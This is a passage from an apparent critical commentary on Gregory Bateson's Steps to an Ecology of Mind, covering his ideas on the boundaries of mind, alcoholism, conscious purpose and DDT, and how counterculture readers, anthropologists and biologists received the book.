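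In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008), Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected to later theories of this kind on the ground that something can be coupled to a mind without being part of it. The metal strip in a thermostat expands and contracts with the temperature of the room and affects that temperature in turn, but the expansion happens only in the strip. In the same way, thinking could depend on a stick at every step and still happen only in the brain.

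Bateson's rule about boundaries concerns what an explanation must include. To explain why a blind man turned left at the kerb, an investigator has to consider his stick and the street as well as his brain. When the man sits down to lunch, the stick is no longer relevant. The boundary depends on the investigator's question, so the rule cannot settle where the mind is. Bateson nevertheless goes on to say that mind is present in forests and in the whole evolutionary process. This follows easily from his definition of mind as any self-correcting circuit of differences, but the definition gives no reason to think that a forest feels or wants anything.

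Bateson considered his most important generalisation to be that the unit of mind, an organism together with its environment, is also the unit of evolutionary survival. He argued that an organism that destroys its environment destroys itself. That is true in the long run, but natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants now, and a lineage can flourish for a long time by using up what its neighbours need. Bateson also had an ethical reason for the idea. He thought that people who claim all mind for themselves will see the world around them as mindless and theirs to exploit.

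### The self that fights the bottle

"The Cybernetics of 'Self'" (1971) applies Bateson's ideas about the boundaries of the mind to alcoholics, who he thought were being ruined by drawing the boundary of the self in the wrong place. Friends urge an alcoholic to be strong, and when sober he agrees with them. He sees his self and the bottle as opponents in a symmetrical contest, like the boasting matches in Bateson's work on schismogenesis. The contest needs an opponent, but once he has stayed sober for a while he has nothing left to resist, and the way to prove his strength again is to risk a drink.

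The first step of Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) is to admit that one is powerless over alcohol, and the second is to believe that a greater Power could restore one's sanity. Bateson thought these steps corrected the drinker's view of where the self ends, because the self is a small part of a larger system and no part can control the whole. AA suggests that anyone in doubt go to a bar, start drinking and try to stop abruptly. Bateson compares this test to telling a driver to brake hard on a slippery road. A drinker who "hits bottom" panics like a driver who finds that the vehicle is running away with him.

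Bateson had little evidence. He relied on AA's publications and on a few patients he had worked with from 1949 to 1952, most of them diagnosed with schizophrenia, and he feared he had helped them "not at all". His high opinion of AA has held up fairly well, better than his explanation of how it works. In a 2020 Cochrane review, John Kelly, Keith Humphreys and Marica Ferri found that structured programmes for getting patients into AA led to more continuous abstinence than treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. But Kelly's research suggests that AA works mainly by changing members' circles of friends and by making them more confident that they can stay sober in company. That confidence is awkward for Bateson's explanation because it is close to the "I can" that he blamed for relapse.

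### The case against conscious purpose

In two papers from the late 1960s, Bateson had already made a broader argument about everyone who acts on a plan. He began by claiming that living systems keep potential runaways in check. Every species can produce more young than are needed to replace the parents, and an oak wood of perhaps a thousand species keeps all those tendencies in balance. If someone kills the thrushes, other populations will shoot up or collapse until they reach a new stopping place. Good regulation acts before harm is done. Rising carbon dioxide makes people breathe while they still have plenty of oxygen, and a diver who learns to ignore that signal is in danger.

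Consciousness receives only a small part of what goes on in the mind. Bateson compares it to a television screen. A set that also reported on its own workings would need extra circuits, and reporting on those circuits would need still more, so full coverage is impossible. This proves that consciousness is incomplete, but to show that it is also distorted, Bateson needs the further claim that purpose selects what reaches it.

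Bateson's best evidence about selection is a demonstration by the perception researcher Adelbert Ames. A pack of cigarettes stood three feet from the viewer and a book of matches six feet away. The viewer looked through a hole in a plank and slid the plank sideways. This worked a hidden lever that reversed the way near and far objects normally shift against each other. The viewer then saw a tiny book of matches close by and a huge pack of cigarettes behind it, although he knew where they really were. Ames showed that people build what they see by processes they can neither observe nor control, but not that their purposes decide what they see. Bateson admitted that very little was known about the rules of selection.

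Purpose, he went on, reasons in straight lines: D is desirable, B leads to C and C leads to D, so do B. A person who thinks like this sees arcs, pieces of circuits, and misses the rest of the loop. Bateson's example was medicine, which he called a bag of tricks. Once researchers had a vaccine for polio, they moved on to cancer without learning how the body regulates itself as a whole. (He exaggerated: the book he cites on the body's self-regulation was by a physiologist, Walter Cannon.)

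People had thought this way for a million years without wrecking the planet, but Bateson argued that it had become dangerous because machinery, weapons and pesticides now let them act on their partial views on a large scale. He thought companies and political parties made matters worse. A man in a boardroom, for example, is supposed to think only about the company's interests, though Bateson added that, mercifully, he never quite manages it.

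Bateson concluded that purposive reason, without help from art, religion or dreams, is "necessarily pathogenic". His premises support a weaker conclusion, that people who see only part of a circuit will often do unexpected damage. Whether that damage is inevitable depends on how quickly they notice it and whether they can stop.

### DDT

The insecticide DDT was Bateson's main example. He told Hawaiian senators in 1970 that its discovery in 1939 had seemed to meet the need for bigger harvests and for protecting troops from malaria. By 1950 scientists knew it was seriously toxic to many other animals, but by then manufacturers had invested heavily, insects were becoming resistant, the animals that ate them were dying and the human population was growing. He said the world had become addicted to what had started as a stopgap.

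In an earlier essay he had described the loop itself. Spraying kills the insects, their predators starve or eat poisoned prey, and farmers then have to spray more to do the work the predators used to do. The Italian mathematician Vito Volterra had published equations in 1926 that show when this happens. Let x be the number of pests and y the number of predators:

dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = exy − cy

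Pests multiply at rate a and predators die off at rate c, while b and e describe how much each meeting reduces the pests and increases the predators. Over time the pests average c/e and the predators a/b. If a poison kills both at rate h, with h smaller than a, the averages become (c + h)/e and (a − h)/b, so there are more pests and fewer predators. If c is 0.5, a is 1 and h is 0.25, the pests increase by half and the predators fall by a quarter. Something similar happened in Californian citrus groves in the 1940s, when DDT killed the ladybirds that had kept a scale insect under control and the scale insect's numbers surged again.

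Bateson's forecasts were much less reliable than his diagnosis. He told the senators it was reasonably certain that all fish-eating birds and land birds of prey were doomed. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972, and ospreys, bald eagles and peregrine falcons recovered. Some countries still spray it inside houses against malaria, which exposes wildlife far less than spraying fields. Bateson also considered the lives DDT saved part of the problem, because they added to the population, and elsewhere he described epidemics and famine as age-old correctives. His account of circuits does not require that judgement.

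### Can anyone plan without repeating the mistake?

The recovery of the birds suggests an obvious reply to Bateson, that conscious thought can evidently represent loops. Scientists found the harm, traced it through the food chain and persuaded a government to act, all deliberately. Volterra had described the circuit before DDT was used as an insecticide.

Bateson thought cybernetics offered a hope of seeing our follies more clearly, and he wanted an advanced civilisation to keep its computers. Stewart Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, interviewed him for a 1973 *Harper's* article. In the fuller version in *II Cybernetic Frontiers* (Brand, 1974), Bateson says that bad thinking had done great harm but that this was no argument against thinking. He worried, though, about habits of thought. In *Form, Substance, and Difference* he said that he could explain the new way of thinking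 but still felt, when he cut down a tree, that "I" was cutting it down. He added that nobody should trust policy decisions from people who, like him, lacked the habit of thinking in the new way.

Ecologists have a different complaint, that nature is often not in balance to begin with. In 1972 Robert May showed mathematically that a large, randomly connected ecosystem is stable only if

s√(nC) < 1

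where n is the number of species, C is the share of possible links between them that exist, and s is the typical strength of a link compared with each species' own self-restraint. With s at 0.2 and C at 0.1, a hundred species give 0.63 and are stable. A thousand, Bateson's figure for an oak wood, give 2 and are not. Real food webs are not random, so some oak woods do last, but complexity alone does not keep them going.

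Bateson never claimed that balance was guaranteed. He told Brand that mature ecosystems are "very unstable" once something disturbs them, and gave the South Downs of England as an example. When he was a boy, sheep and rabbits kept the turf an inch high, with 30 or 40 species of plants in it. Then cars came, and farmers removed the sheep because they strayed onto the roads. Later, people deliberately spread a virus that killed the rabbits. When he went back, the grass was three feet high and had about five species. The story illustrates linked consequences well, but it is a poor example of natural balance. The turf was itself partly a product of earlier human purposes, because farmers' sheep had made it what it was, and without grazing most of it would have turned to scrub and then woodland.

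The hardest problem for Bateson is that any cure for purposive thinking has a purpose. When Brand pressed him for a solution, he answered that asking "What do you do about it?" chops up the total ecology. He said he was really talking about Taoism, the Chinese tradition of acting with the course of things, and that asking how to cure a breach of Taoism was asking for another breach. Brand had also wanted to know what the equivalent of Alcoholics Anonymous would be for a whole civilisation, but they never got to it.

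Bateson did not apply this answer strictly, since he testified in favour of an environmental bill, and the book's advice is more practical. He recommends humility, love, art, religion and contact with animals, and points out that a painter may intend to sell a picture but has to let go of that intention while painting it. He accepted Alcoholics Anonymous's single purpose, to carry its message to alcoholics, because it was a form of service and did not set the group against anyone. He advised New York's planners to give the city more flexibility, by which he meant uncommitted capacity for change, and to stop people from using it up immediately. He admitted that stopping them would require a kind of tyranny.

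Bateson's argument still supports the rule that people acting on purpose should watch more than the one thing they want to change and keep the means to stop. A farmer can follow this rule by spraying one field and counting the ladybirds. The rule is more modest than the claim that reason is pathogenic, and the history of DDT supports it better.

### Computers and the rules of the game

In "Pathologies of Epistemology", Bateson attributes thinking to the man, the computer and the environment together, not to the computer alone. He calls the lines between them artificial because they cut across pathways of information. He makes a small exception for a computer that regulates its own temperature, which he says does some simple thinking about that temperature. In the alcoholism essay he adds that the larger circuit "always includes a man".

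That was a fair description of the computers of 1970, but nothing in his theory requires it. A program that writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again completes a loop of trial and error without a person in it, even if a person set the task. By Bateson's criteria, that loop has mental characteristics. Charles Lowney, a philosopher sympathetic to Bateson, argues in *Beautiful Minds* (2021) that a machine could become a mind if it learned to maintain itself as living things do, but that a steam engine with a governor is only part of a mind. Bateson, by contrast, called the simplest self-correcting circuit the simplest unit of mind. His definition therefore includes a thermostat, so meeting it does not establish whether a machine understands or feels anything.

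Bateson also warned about using computers to help decide foreign policy. In "From Versailles to Cybernetics" he says that several governments were doing this with game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. They fed in what seemed to be the rules, along with each side's weapons and grievances, and asked which move was least likely to lose. Bateson argued that whoever follows the computer's answer endorses the rules fed into it and feels less responsible for the decision. If the other side does the same, the rules become more rigid, whereas he thought the real problem was how to change them.

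Bateson names no government or decision, so his account of what states were doing is hard to check. His logic is sound for any model that treats the rules as fixed, but game theory does not have to treat them that way. Thomas Schelling had used it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) to study how rivals can change their situation through commitments and better communication, and economists were beginning to use related mathematics to design rules that produce a desired outcome. Bateson was objecting to how the theory was commonly used, and he complained to Brand about "most of the application" of it.

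### What later writers took

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins applied Bateson's argument about the boundaries of the mind in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), a study of navigation on a US Navy ship. Some sailors took bearings on landmarks, and others recorded them and plotted them on a chart. No one person worked out the ship's position, so Hutchins treated the team and its instruments as the system that did. In "Cognitive Ecology" (2010), he named Bateson's ecology of mind as a source of this approach. Hutchins also made the approach testable, because an observer can follow a bearing from one person to the next and see where an error enters.

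Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, used Bateson's example of the blind man's stick in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) to show how cybernetics unsettled the idea of a self with fixed boundaries. She took the argument seriously but worried about the related habit of treating information as though it needed no body. That criticism applies only partly to Bateson, who said that information has no location but also that it travels only along physical pathways with their own energy.

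The philosopher Luciano Floridi mostly quotes Bateson's phrase "a difference which makes a difference". He reads the first "difference" as a datum, a lack of uniformity in the world, and "makes a difference" as meaning that the datum must be meaningful. He considers MacKay's wording more accurate. His own theory also requires information about the world to be true, whereas Bateson's definition allows a false rumour to count as information if it makes a difference.

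Brosnahan and Lipińska's 2026 account of chatbot delusions takes its argument from the double bind paper. Bateson's remarks on computers suggest another way to study the same cases, treating the user and the chatbot as a single unit. Each reply depends on what the user has typed and affects what the user types next. If each message makes the next a little more extreme, a delusion could grow by runaway even though no single message looks alarming. Researchers could check this by measuring how claims change over whole conversations.

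## How the counterculture and the sciences received the book

In his preface, finished in Honolulu in April 1971, Mark Engel recommended the book to "my brothers and sisters of the new culture", the generation born since Hiroshima. He thought its central idea was that people select and edit what they see until it fits what they already believe. A man who thinks the world's resources are infinite, for example, will not discover his mistake because he will not look for evidence of it. Engel thought psychedelic drugs were the surest way to learn how arbitrary ordinary perception is. But he had seen people who learned this decide that nothing meant anything, and he had been lost in that belief himself. He knew of two ways out. One was religious conversion, and he had tried Taoism. The other was to think things through and take as little as possible on faith, although he admitted that thinking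 had a bad name in his generation.

Engel did not mention circuits or feedback, so anyone who read only his preface would have expected a book about belief. Bateson was also less enthusiastic about drugs. In "Conscious Purpose versus Nature" he interpreted their popularity as a reaction against too much purpose. He doubted that they brought wisdom, because someone who lets the unconscious pour out has only swapped one partial view of the self for another.

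### The London congress

Bateson first gave that lecture in London, at the Congress on the Dialectics of Liberation. A footnote in the book dates it to August 1968, but the congress was held in the summer of 1967. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, the Black Power leader Stokely Carmichael and the poet Allen Ginsberg also attended. The congress is the turning point of Anthony Chaney's *Runaway* (2017), a history of Bateson and the 1960s. In *Bateson's Great Refusal* (2018), a review of Chaney's book, the historian Lilian Calles Barger quotes a participant who said that "the revolutionary left met the mindblowers". The revolutionaries wanted to change institutions, while the mindblowers wanted to change minds, with or without drugs.

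Bateson disappointed both the counterculture and the sciences. He described Western civilisation as an old quarrel between "Romans" and "Palestinians", the imperialists and the people they exploit, and said he did not wish to defend either on this occasion. He thought the downtrodden usually hoped to become middle-class imperialists themselves. He called politicians in power and those in protest "alike utterly ignorant" of the systems they were trying to change. He supposed that President Johnson believed he had followed common sense into Vietnam, and that Johnson blamed the mess on other people's wickedness or his own sin.

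Bateson's diagnosis is clever, but it gave someone like Carmichael very little to use. Even if oppressor and oppressed are two parts of one faulty system, it still matters which of them gives way. The Voting Rights Act passed in 1965 because people took a side and pursued a purpose.

Chaney discusses another difficulty in *Anthony Chaney Responds*, his reply to reviewers. Bateson was asking people who had grown up hating totalitarianism and prizing free expression to think of the whole before its parts. Fascists had also described the nation as a single body, and a historian who corresponded with Bateson warned him of "the siren to be feared". The reviewer Michael Kramer worried about a later temptation, that people who trust systems to balance themselves will end up trusting the free market. Chaney answers that, in Bateson's terms, a market preserves whatever premises people bring to it,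 including the premise that everyone must maximise his own gain. This answer defends Bateson against the suggestion that he admired markets, but some of his readers may still have admired them.

The congress also heard an early discussion of global warming, which Chaney suggests may have been the first before a lay audience. But in 1958 *The Unchained Goddess*, a film made for American television, had already told viewers that carbon dioxide from factories and cars might be warming the climate and could melt the polar ice.

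### Stewart Brand's promotion

Barger notes that Bateson never built an institution or a movement, but Stewart Brand already had a large readership. Brand had spent three years going through books for the *Whole Earth Catalog*, looking for one that connected cybernetics with religious ideas about wholeness, and in the summer of 1972 he found *Steps*. He says he wanted to replace some of his own habits of thought with Bateson's, and a magazine article gave him a reason to spend time with him. He took his tape recorder to two of Bateson's classes at Santa Cruz and then to Bateson's half-finished house in Big Sur. *Harper's* published the article in November 1973 and paid $1,000, which the two men split.

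In *II Cybernetic Frontiers* (1974), Brand printed a longer version of his piece on Bateson together with his *Rolling Stone* article about computer hackers. The hackers loved Spacewar, a game they played at Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere on machines that institutions had bought for serious work. The two subjects are an odd pair because Bateson kept away from computers, but Brand put them together because he thought both subverted "conscious purposefulness". Planners had expected computers to provide control, and the hackers were using them for fun. Brand thought the hacker article was better, but he put the "awkward" one on Bateson first because he expected Bateson's ideas to affect, indirectly, "damn near everybody's lives". The first printing was 20,000 paperbacks and 1,500 hardbacks.

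Brand enthusiastically read the book as a rigorous scientific refutation of the idea that rational science can save us, but Bateson's case against conscious purpose doesn't refute anything that general.

Brand's readers encountered Bateson alongside very mixed material. The first issue of *CoEvolution Quarterly*, the magazine Brand started in March 1974 as a supplement to the catalogue, included an essay on energy and adaptation by the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, advice on choosing a down vest, and a recommendation to hoard beans before the food shortages that Brand and his colleagues expected by the following winter. On the opening page they wrote that "Ecology maintains" and "Coevolution learns". They used "coevolution" to mean species changing in response to each other, as when milkweeds develop new poisons and caterpillars develop a tolerance for them, a circuit Bateson would have recognised.

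Brand also recommended *Steps* in the Whole Earth publications. Tarnmoor's blog post *A Very Influential Book Back Then* (2025) reprints his note, which says he had learned to tell people to read the book backwards, starting with the broad late essays on mind and ecology and then tracing where their premises came from. This is good advice for someone who might otherwise give up in the middle of Part III, but such a reader meets the conclusions first, where Bateson sounds most confident, and may never reach the older papers in which he was less sure. By November 1978 the Ballantine paperback, with an endorsement from Brand, was in its seventh printing.

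### Bewildered or intoxicated

People who bought the book did not always understand it. John Brockman, who became Bateson's literary agent in 1973, describes two very different audiences in *Gregory Bateson* (2004). That spring, Alan Watts, who wrote about Zen, and the dolphin researcher John Lilly held a ten-day meeting at Big Sur, which they called the American University of Masters. The other invited speakers were in awe of Bateson. In June about forty people, most of whom had paid $100, came to hear him talk for two days on the ecology of mind. They were interested in self-help, but he talked about schismogenesis, deutero-learning, metaphor and sacrament, and at least a third of them had left by the end of the first day. When Brockman asked him why he bothered, Bateson said, "One simply keeps going". Brockman was his friend and made money from his books, so he had no motive to exaggerate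 the walkout.

Even those who stayed with Bateson had not always understood him. In her 1987 preface, Mary Catherine Bateson recalled that people were "bewildered or intoxicated" by her father rather than simply agreeing or disagreeing with him. She wrote that "intoxication and conversion" were common responses even to essays this abstract, and that readers relied on intuition for part of the argument. She thought readers in 1972 were likely to say that the book made no sense, but by 1987 its vocabulary had become so familiar that they were likely to think they understood it when they didn't. She asked for critical reading, and said her father had valued a good argument more than adulation.

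### What anthropologists did with it

Critical reading was more likely to come from the professions. In a 1974 review of *Steps* in *American Anthropologist*, the anthropologist Roger Keesing wrote that Bateson looked past things to "a world of pattern and form", and that seeing what others do not is lonely. Levy and Rappaport quote this in their obituary of Bateson and say they shared the vision, at least in part.

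Keesing, Levy and Rappaport were all close to Bateson. Guddemi (2009), in *The Ecology of the Anthropological Mind*, describes how Keesing got to know Bateson as an undergraduate at Stanford in the 1950s and later lobbied him to take a post at Santa Cruz. Robert Levy, then a psychiatrist in San Francisco, sat in on Bateson's classes for about ten years, and Bateson considered asking him to write the introduction to *Steps*. Rappaport first met Bateson in 1968. Guddemi finds that *Naven* and the Balinese work have a secure place in anthropology, but that the later ideas have influenced relatively few anthropologists. The three he studies had all encountered those ideas before the book appeared. On this evidence, Bateson's deepest influence on anthropology came more through teaching and friendship than through *Steps*.

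Readers used Bateson's ideas in very different ways. Keesing used them as tools within ordinary anthropology. He defined ritual as a stylised, serious and scripted kind of play that people recognise by its frame rather than its content, and he suggested that a ritual works mainly through the way people think while inside that frame. He was arguing against colleagues who looked for a ritual's power in hidden symbols. He also put Bateson's ideas on play and art into a textbook that went through several editions, so many undergraduates probably learned about Bateson without reading *Steps*.

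Levy made more direct use of Bateson's theory of mind. In *Tahitians* (1973) he discussed the *mahu*, a man whose homosexuality was public and locally recognised. Villagers told him that each village normally had one. Levy argued that the other men defined themselves by contrast with the *mahu*, whose role was therefore "part of men's minds". This applies Bateson's rule about boundaries sensibly, because an explanation of how those men saw themselves would be incomplete without the *mahu*. Levy applied Learning III less strictly. He thought that contact between cultures could produce it, both in anthropologists and in the Newars he studied in Nepal, who had begun to see their own certainties as constructed. Bateson had expected it to be much rarer, and a person can notice that a belief is constructed without being able to exchange it easily.

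Rappaport had become known for a cybernetic study, *Pigs for the Ancestors* (1968), which argued that the ritual cycle of the Maring people of New Guinea helped to regulate their relations with their land, pigs and neighbours, mostly without their intending it. The book cites Bateson only once, for *Naven*. In *Culture and Practical Reason* (1976), Marshall Sahlins attacked Rappaport's approach as a new version of functionalism, the habit of explaining customs by what they do for the system, and he criticised Bateson's ecology of mind on the same grounds. Anthropologists have found schismogenesis, which Bateson wrote about in 1935, the easiest part of *Steps* to reuse. Guddemi notes that Sahlins himself returned to Bateson in *Apologies to Thucydides* (2004) for schismogenesis, though not for cybernetics. David Graeber and David Wengrow also drew heavily on the idea in *The Dawn of Everything*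 (2021) to explain why neighbouring peoples so often define themselves against each other.

### A budget for flexibility

Biologists had a more technical paper to consider, "The Role of Somatic Change in Evolution," which Bateson published in the journal *Evolution* in 1963. Somatic changes are those a body makes during its life, such as tanning in the sun or panting at high altitude. Bateson argued that the capacity for such changes is limited, that evolution uses it up, and that something must therefore replenish it.

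Bateson's example is an imaginary ancestor of the giraffe with a new gene for a long neck. The gene does not provide a stronger heart, so the body itself has to enlarge the heart, and perhaps adjust its muscles, reflexes and ways of escaping predators. Each adjustment narrows what the body can still do. Bateson expressed this with sets: if one mutation is compatible with a set of bodily states s₁, and a second with a set s₂, an animal that carries both can live only in the states common to the two sets.

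Bateson concluded that each new demand on a body removes a fraction of its remaining possible states, not a fixed number. Suppose, using numbers that are not his, that a body has 1,000 possible states and each demand rules out half of those still open. After ten demands, about one is left, whereas losing 50 states each time would leave 500. He inferred that a species that acquired only outwardly useful mutations would eventually be unable to adjust to anything more.

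Other mutations could rescue the long-necked animal by doing genetically what its body already does by effort. If its descendants acquire a gene for a big heart, the gene gives them nothing they lacked, but it frees the circuits that had been enlarging the heart to handle other emergencies. Bateson compared this to a wise legislator, who rarely invents rules and usually turns existing custom into law. The result looks like the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory that offspring inherit what their parents' bodies acquired, but it needs only random mutation and natural selection. Bateson thought real Lamarckian inheritance would be fatal because it would fix every variable in the circuit, including those that must stay free to change.

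He also considered the opposite case. If conditions keep changing every few generations, a species may benefit when control of a trait shifts back from the genes to the body. He used this to explain why evolution seems in the long run to favour animals that regulate themselves, such as warm-blooded ones, and then animals that regulate their surroundings, such as people.

Bateson acknowledged that the evidence was incomplete. The British biologist C. H. Waddington had treated developing fruit flies with ether, which gave some a partly doubled thorax, and bred from those. After many generations, some flies developed the abnormality without any ether. This showed that a change first produced by the environment can become genetic. But Waddington had chosen which flies would breed, so he had not shown that this shift helps an animal survive. Bateson proposed an experiment with two stresses, one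 to produce the trait and the other to kill the animals with the least flexibility to spare. He knew of no evidence that demands on an animal's flexibility multiply when combined.

Two demands on the body may not always need separate adjustments, since a bigger heart can serve a long neck and a long run equally well. The argument from necessity is also weaker than it looks, because a species that ran out of flexibility might stop changing or die out, as most species have.

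Later genetic research has partly tested Bateson's example of altitude. He described how a man who moves up to 10,000 feet pants at first and then acclimatises, which leaves panting available for other emergencies. Part of acclimatisation is an increase in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. If genetic change reproduced this adjustment, populations that had lived at high altitude for thousands of years should have high haemoglobin from birth. Cynthia Beall and colleagues reported in 2010 that Tibetans have gene variants associated with unusually low haemoglobin for the altitude. Too much haemoglobin thickens the blood, so selection seems to have favoured a different solution. This supports Bateson's view that bodily adjustment has drawbacks, but genetic change in Tibetans has not reproduced the adjustment.

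### Why evolutionists paid little attention

Brockman writes that evolutionary biologists should have been Bateson's natural audience but had little interest in him, and that the leading ones thought his ideas muddled. He names none of them and is describing Bateson's evolutionary thinking in general, so we can't infer how they received the 1963 paper. That paper appeared in a leading journal of evolutionary biology, and Levy and Rappaport say it influenced some biologists. They cite a 1974 article by Lawrence Slobodkin and Anatol Rapoport, which treated evolution as a game in which the only prize is to go on playing.

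It had limited influence, for fairly obvious reasons. Bateson gave no way to measure flexibility, and he said that the mutations his argument needed would usually be invisible, because they produce what the body was already producing. In London he also called Lamarck "probably the greatest biologist in history", which can't have helped, since most biologists considered the theory associated with Lamarck's name dead.

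Bateson expected hostility from evolutionists. He planned a book called *The Evolutionary Idea*, in which the things that survive would be descriptions that remain true for longer, rather than organisms. He told Brockman that evolutionists were "an anxious, conservative, and spiteful bunch", and later that he was too old and too sick to fight them. The project became *Mind and Nature* (1979). Biologists did later take up the subject of bodily adjustment. In *Developmental Plasticity and Evolution* (2003), Mary Jane West-Eberhard argued that genes often follow changes in the body instead of starting them. She supported this with many cases from living species, which Bateson had not done.

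The paper's fullest use was outside biology. In *Ritual and Religion in the Making of Humanity* (1999), as Guddemi explains, Rappaport applied the budget of flexibility to societies. A society first meets a shock with responses that are demanding but easy to reverse. If the shock keeps coming, the society changes its structure, which makes each recurrence less demanding but is hard to undo. A village might share food in one dry year, for example, and dig a reservoir after the fifth. Rappaport thought religion helped keep societies flexible because its most sacred statements prescribe almost nothing specific. For a belief to be beyond question, he wrote, "it is important that no one understand it". Trouble comes when people make a specific rule sacred, and he gave the Catholic ban on contraception as an example.

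### The complaints and a reply

Reviewers outside anthropology also wrote about *Steps*, including Harding in the *New York Review of Books*. Two decades later, Sebastian Kraemer (1993), of the Tavistock Clinic in London, reviewed it for the "Books Reconsidered" series in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*. He began by saying that it was a collection of essays rather than a book, and that reconsidering it had been difficult. He found some pieces "stunningly fresh and inspiring" and others "infuriating and confusing". He admired the Introduction for treating the opening of Genesis, where God divides light from darkness and water from water, as a scientific statement about how order arises.

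Levy and Rappaport report the two most repeated complaints about Bateson, both from reviews of *Mind and Nature*. The anthropologist Terence Turner observed in 1980 that some readers dismissed Bateson because he went straight from the most general principles to examples and linked them by analogy. He seemed to skip the middle range, where anthropologists ask how, say, a particular kinship system works. In the same year the neuroscientist Steven Rose complained in the *Times Literary Supplement* that Bateson discussed proof and objectivity without acknowledging Karl Popper or Paul Feyerabend. Rose allowed that this might be the grandeur of a profound mind, but leaned towards "the irritating intellectual sloppiness of an autodidact". A few years earlier, in the same paper's 75th anniversary issue, the psychoanalyst Charles Rycroft had named Bateson the most underrated writer of those 75 years.

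Rose's complaint fits *Steps* less well. Many of its essays first appeared in journals or conference volumes and have the usual footnotes. In the paper on somatic change, Bateson cites Waddington, Ashby and several geneticists, and says which of his claims their work supports. He documents his claims much less in the late lectures, which readers who follow Brand's advice will read first.

Turner's point applies to both books. Levy and Rappaport reply that the leap was Bateson's "conscious and committed method", and quote his complaint in the Introduction to *Steps* about the shortage of fundamentals. They are right that he made the leap on purpose. But the middle range he skipped is also where other people can check an idea, by agreeing on what counts as a case and then counting cases. The double bind did badly at that stage, and Bateson's deliberate choice to skip it does not make up for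 that failure.

### How people read it now

Historians now read *Steps* as a document of its period as well as a theory. In *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), Andrew Pickering places Bateson in a group of British cyberneticians with Ashby and the psychiatrist R. D. Laing. He argues that their cybernetics was much less about control than the word suggests. They saw the world as ultimately unknowable and always capable of producing something new, a view that Pickering argues offers an alternative to the urge to dominate nature.

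Other writers apply the book to current technology. Brosnahan and Lipińska's 2026 paper on chatbot delusions uses one essay in detail. Honest Broker's *Why Gregory Bateson Matters* makes the broader claim that Bateson would have understood the risks of the dominance of Facebook, Amazon and Google. That is plausible, given what he said about companies as collections of parts of people, but it can't be tested. The blogger who reprinted Brand's note in June 2025 had never read *Steps*, but it had influenced several of his friends who were film historians and critics, and he now thought he would find a copy.

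Citation counts are a poor guide to which essays matter most, because scholars usually cite the whole collection as "Bateson 1972", whichever essay they mean, and some of the papers are also cited from their original journals. Any ranking is a judgement. The double bind paper has probably prompted the most research, and the essays on play and on the levels of learning have probably spread furthest beyond their original fields. The paper on somatic change, which Levy and Rappaport considered important, is probably among the least read.
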